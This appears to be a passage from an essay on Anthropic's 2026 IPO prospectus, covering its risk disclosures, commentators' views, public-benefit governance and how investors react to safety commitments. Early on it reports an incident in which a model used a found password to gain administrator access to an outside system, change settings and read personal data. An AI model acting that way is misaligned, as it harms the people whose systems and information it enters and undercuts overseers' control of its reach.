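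The words "have been" are probably there for a legal reason. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue Google's parent company for describing a security problem as something that might happen when it allegedly already had. Anthropic accordingly tells investors about real incidents. In one, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

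Duball quotes Anthropic's warning that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubts whether the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warns that the Pentagon dispute could seriously hurt its reputation however the courts rule.

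Mills found the document "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". Mills was comparing it with ordinary prospectuses, and it is far more candid than those, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with Amodei's essays, which are less bland. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He also took the company to mean that it would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model, so investors who relied on his reading would have underestimated its willingness to act alone.

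Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is really about securities law, which requires companies to disclose what could hurt the investment, so they need not say much about a disaster that would kill people without affecting the share price.

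The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Although the purpose is meant to benefit humanity, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how the directors strike the balance.

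### How investors respond to safety promises

Analysts mostly treat safety as a business risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026), an analyst describes rogue AI as an operational problem that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Before Anthropic filed for its IPO, PitchBook (2026) gave its governance 8 points, a score that could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once investors knew who would control the company. Neither analysis measures how investors react to a safety promise.

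Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how much a share price would have moved without the news and subtract that from its actual movement that day. I know of no good event study of AI safety commitments, so the nearest evidence comes from research on corporate responsibility in general. The finance scholar Philipp Krüger reported in 2015 that investors reacted strongly and negatively to bad news about a company's social conduct, and slightly negatively to good news, though they welcomed good news from companies with a poor record. News with more legal or economic content moved prices more.

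If AI investors behave the same way, publishing a page of principles should barely move a company's share price, and receiving a subpoena should move it more. A company whose models had recently broken into other people's systems might gain from announcing a serious safety effort, because it would be addressing a problem investors already knew about.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its training delay. Suppose the market's own rise explained 1.5 points of that, leaving 5.5. If the shares typically move by 4% a day for unrelated reasons, a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance about one day in six. Researchers normally use months of earlier trading to estimate these figures, and Anthropic had been on the market for less than two weeks. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show whether investors valued the caution or were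 relieved that the delay was only six weeks.
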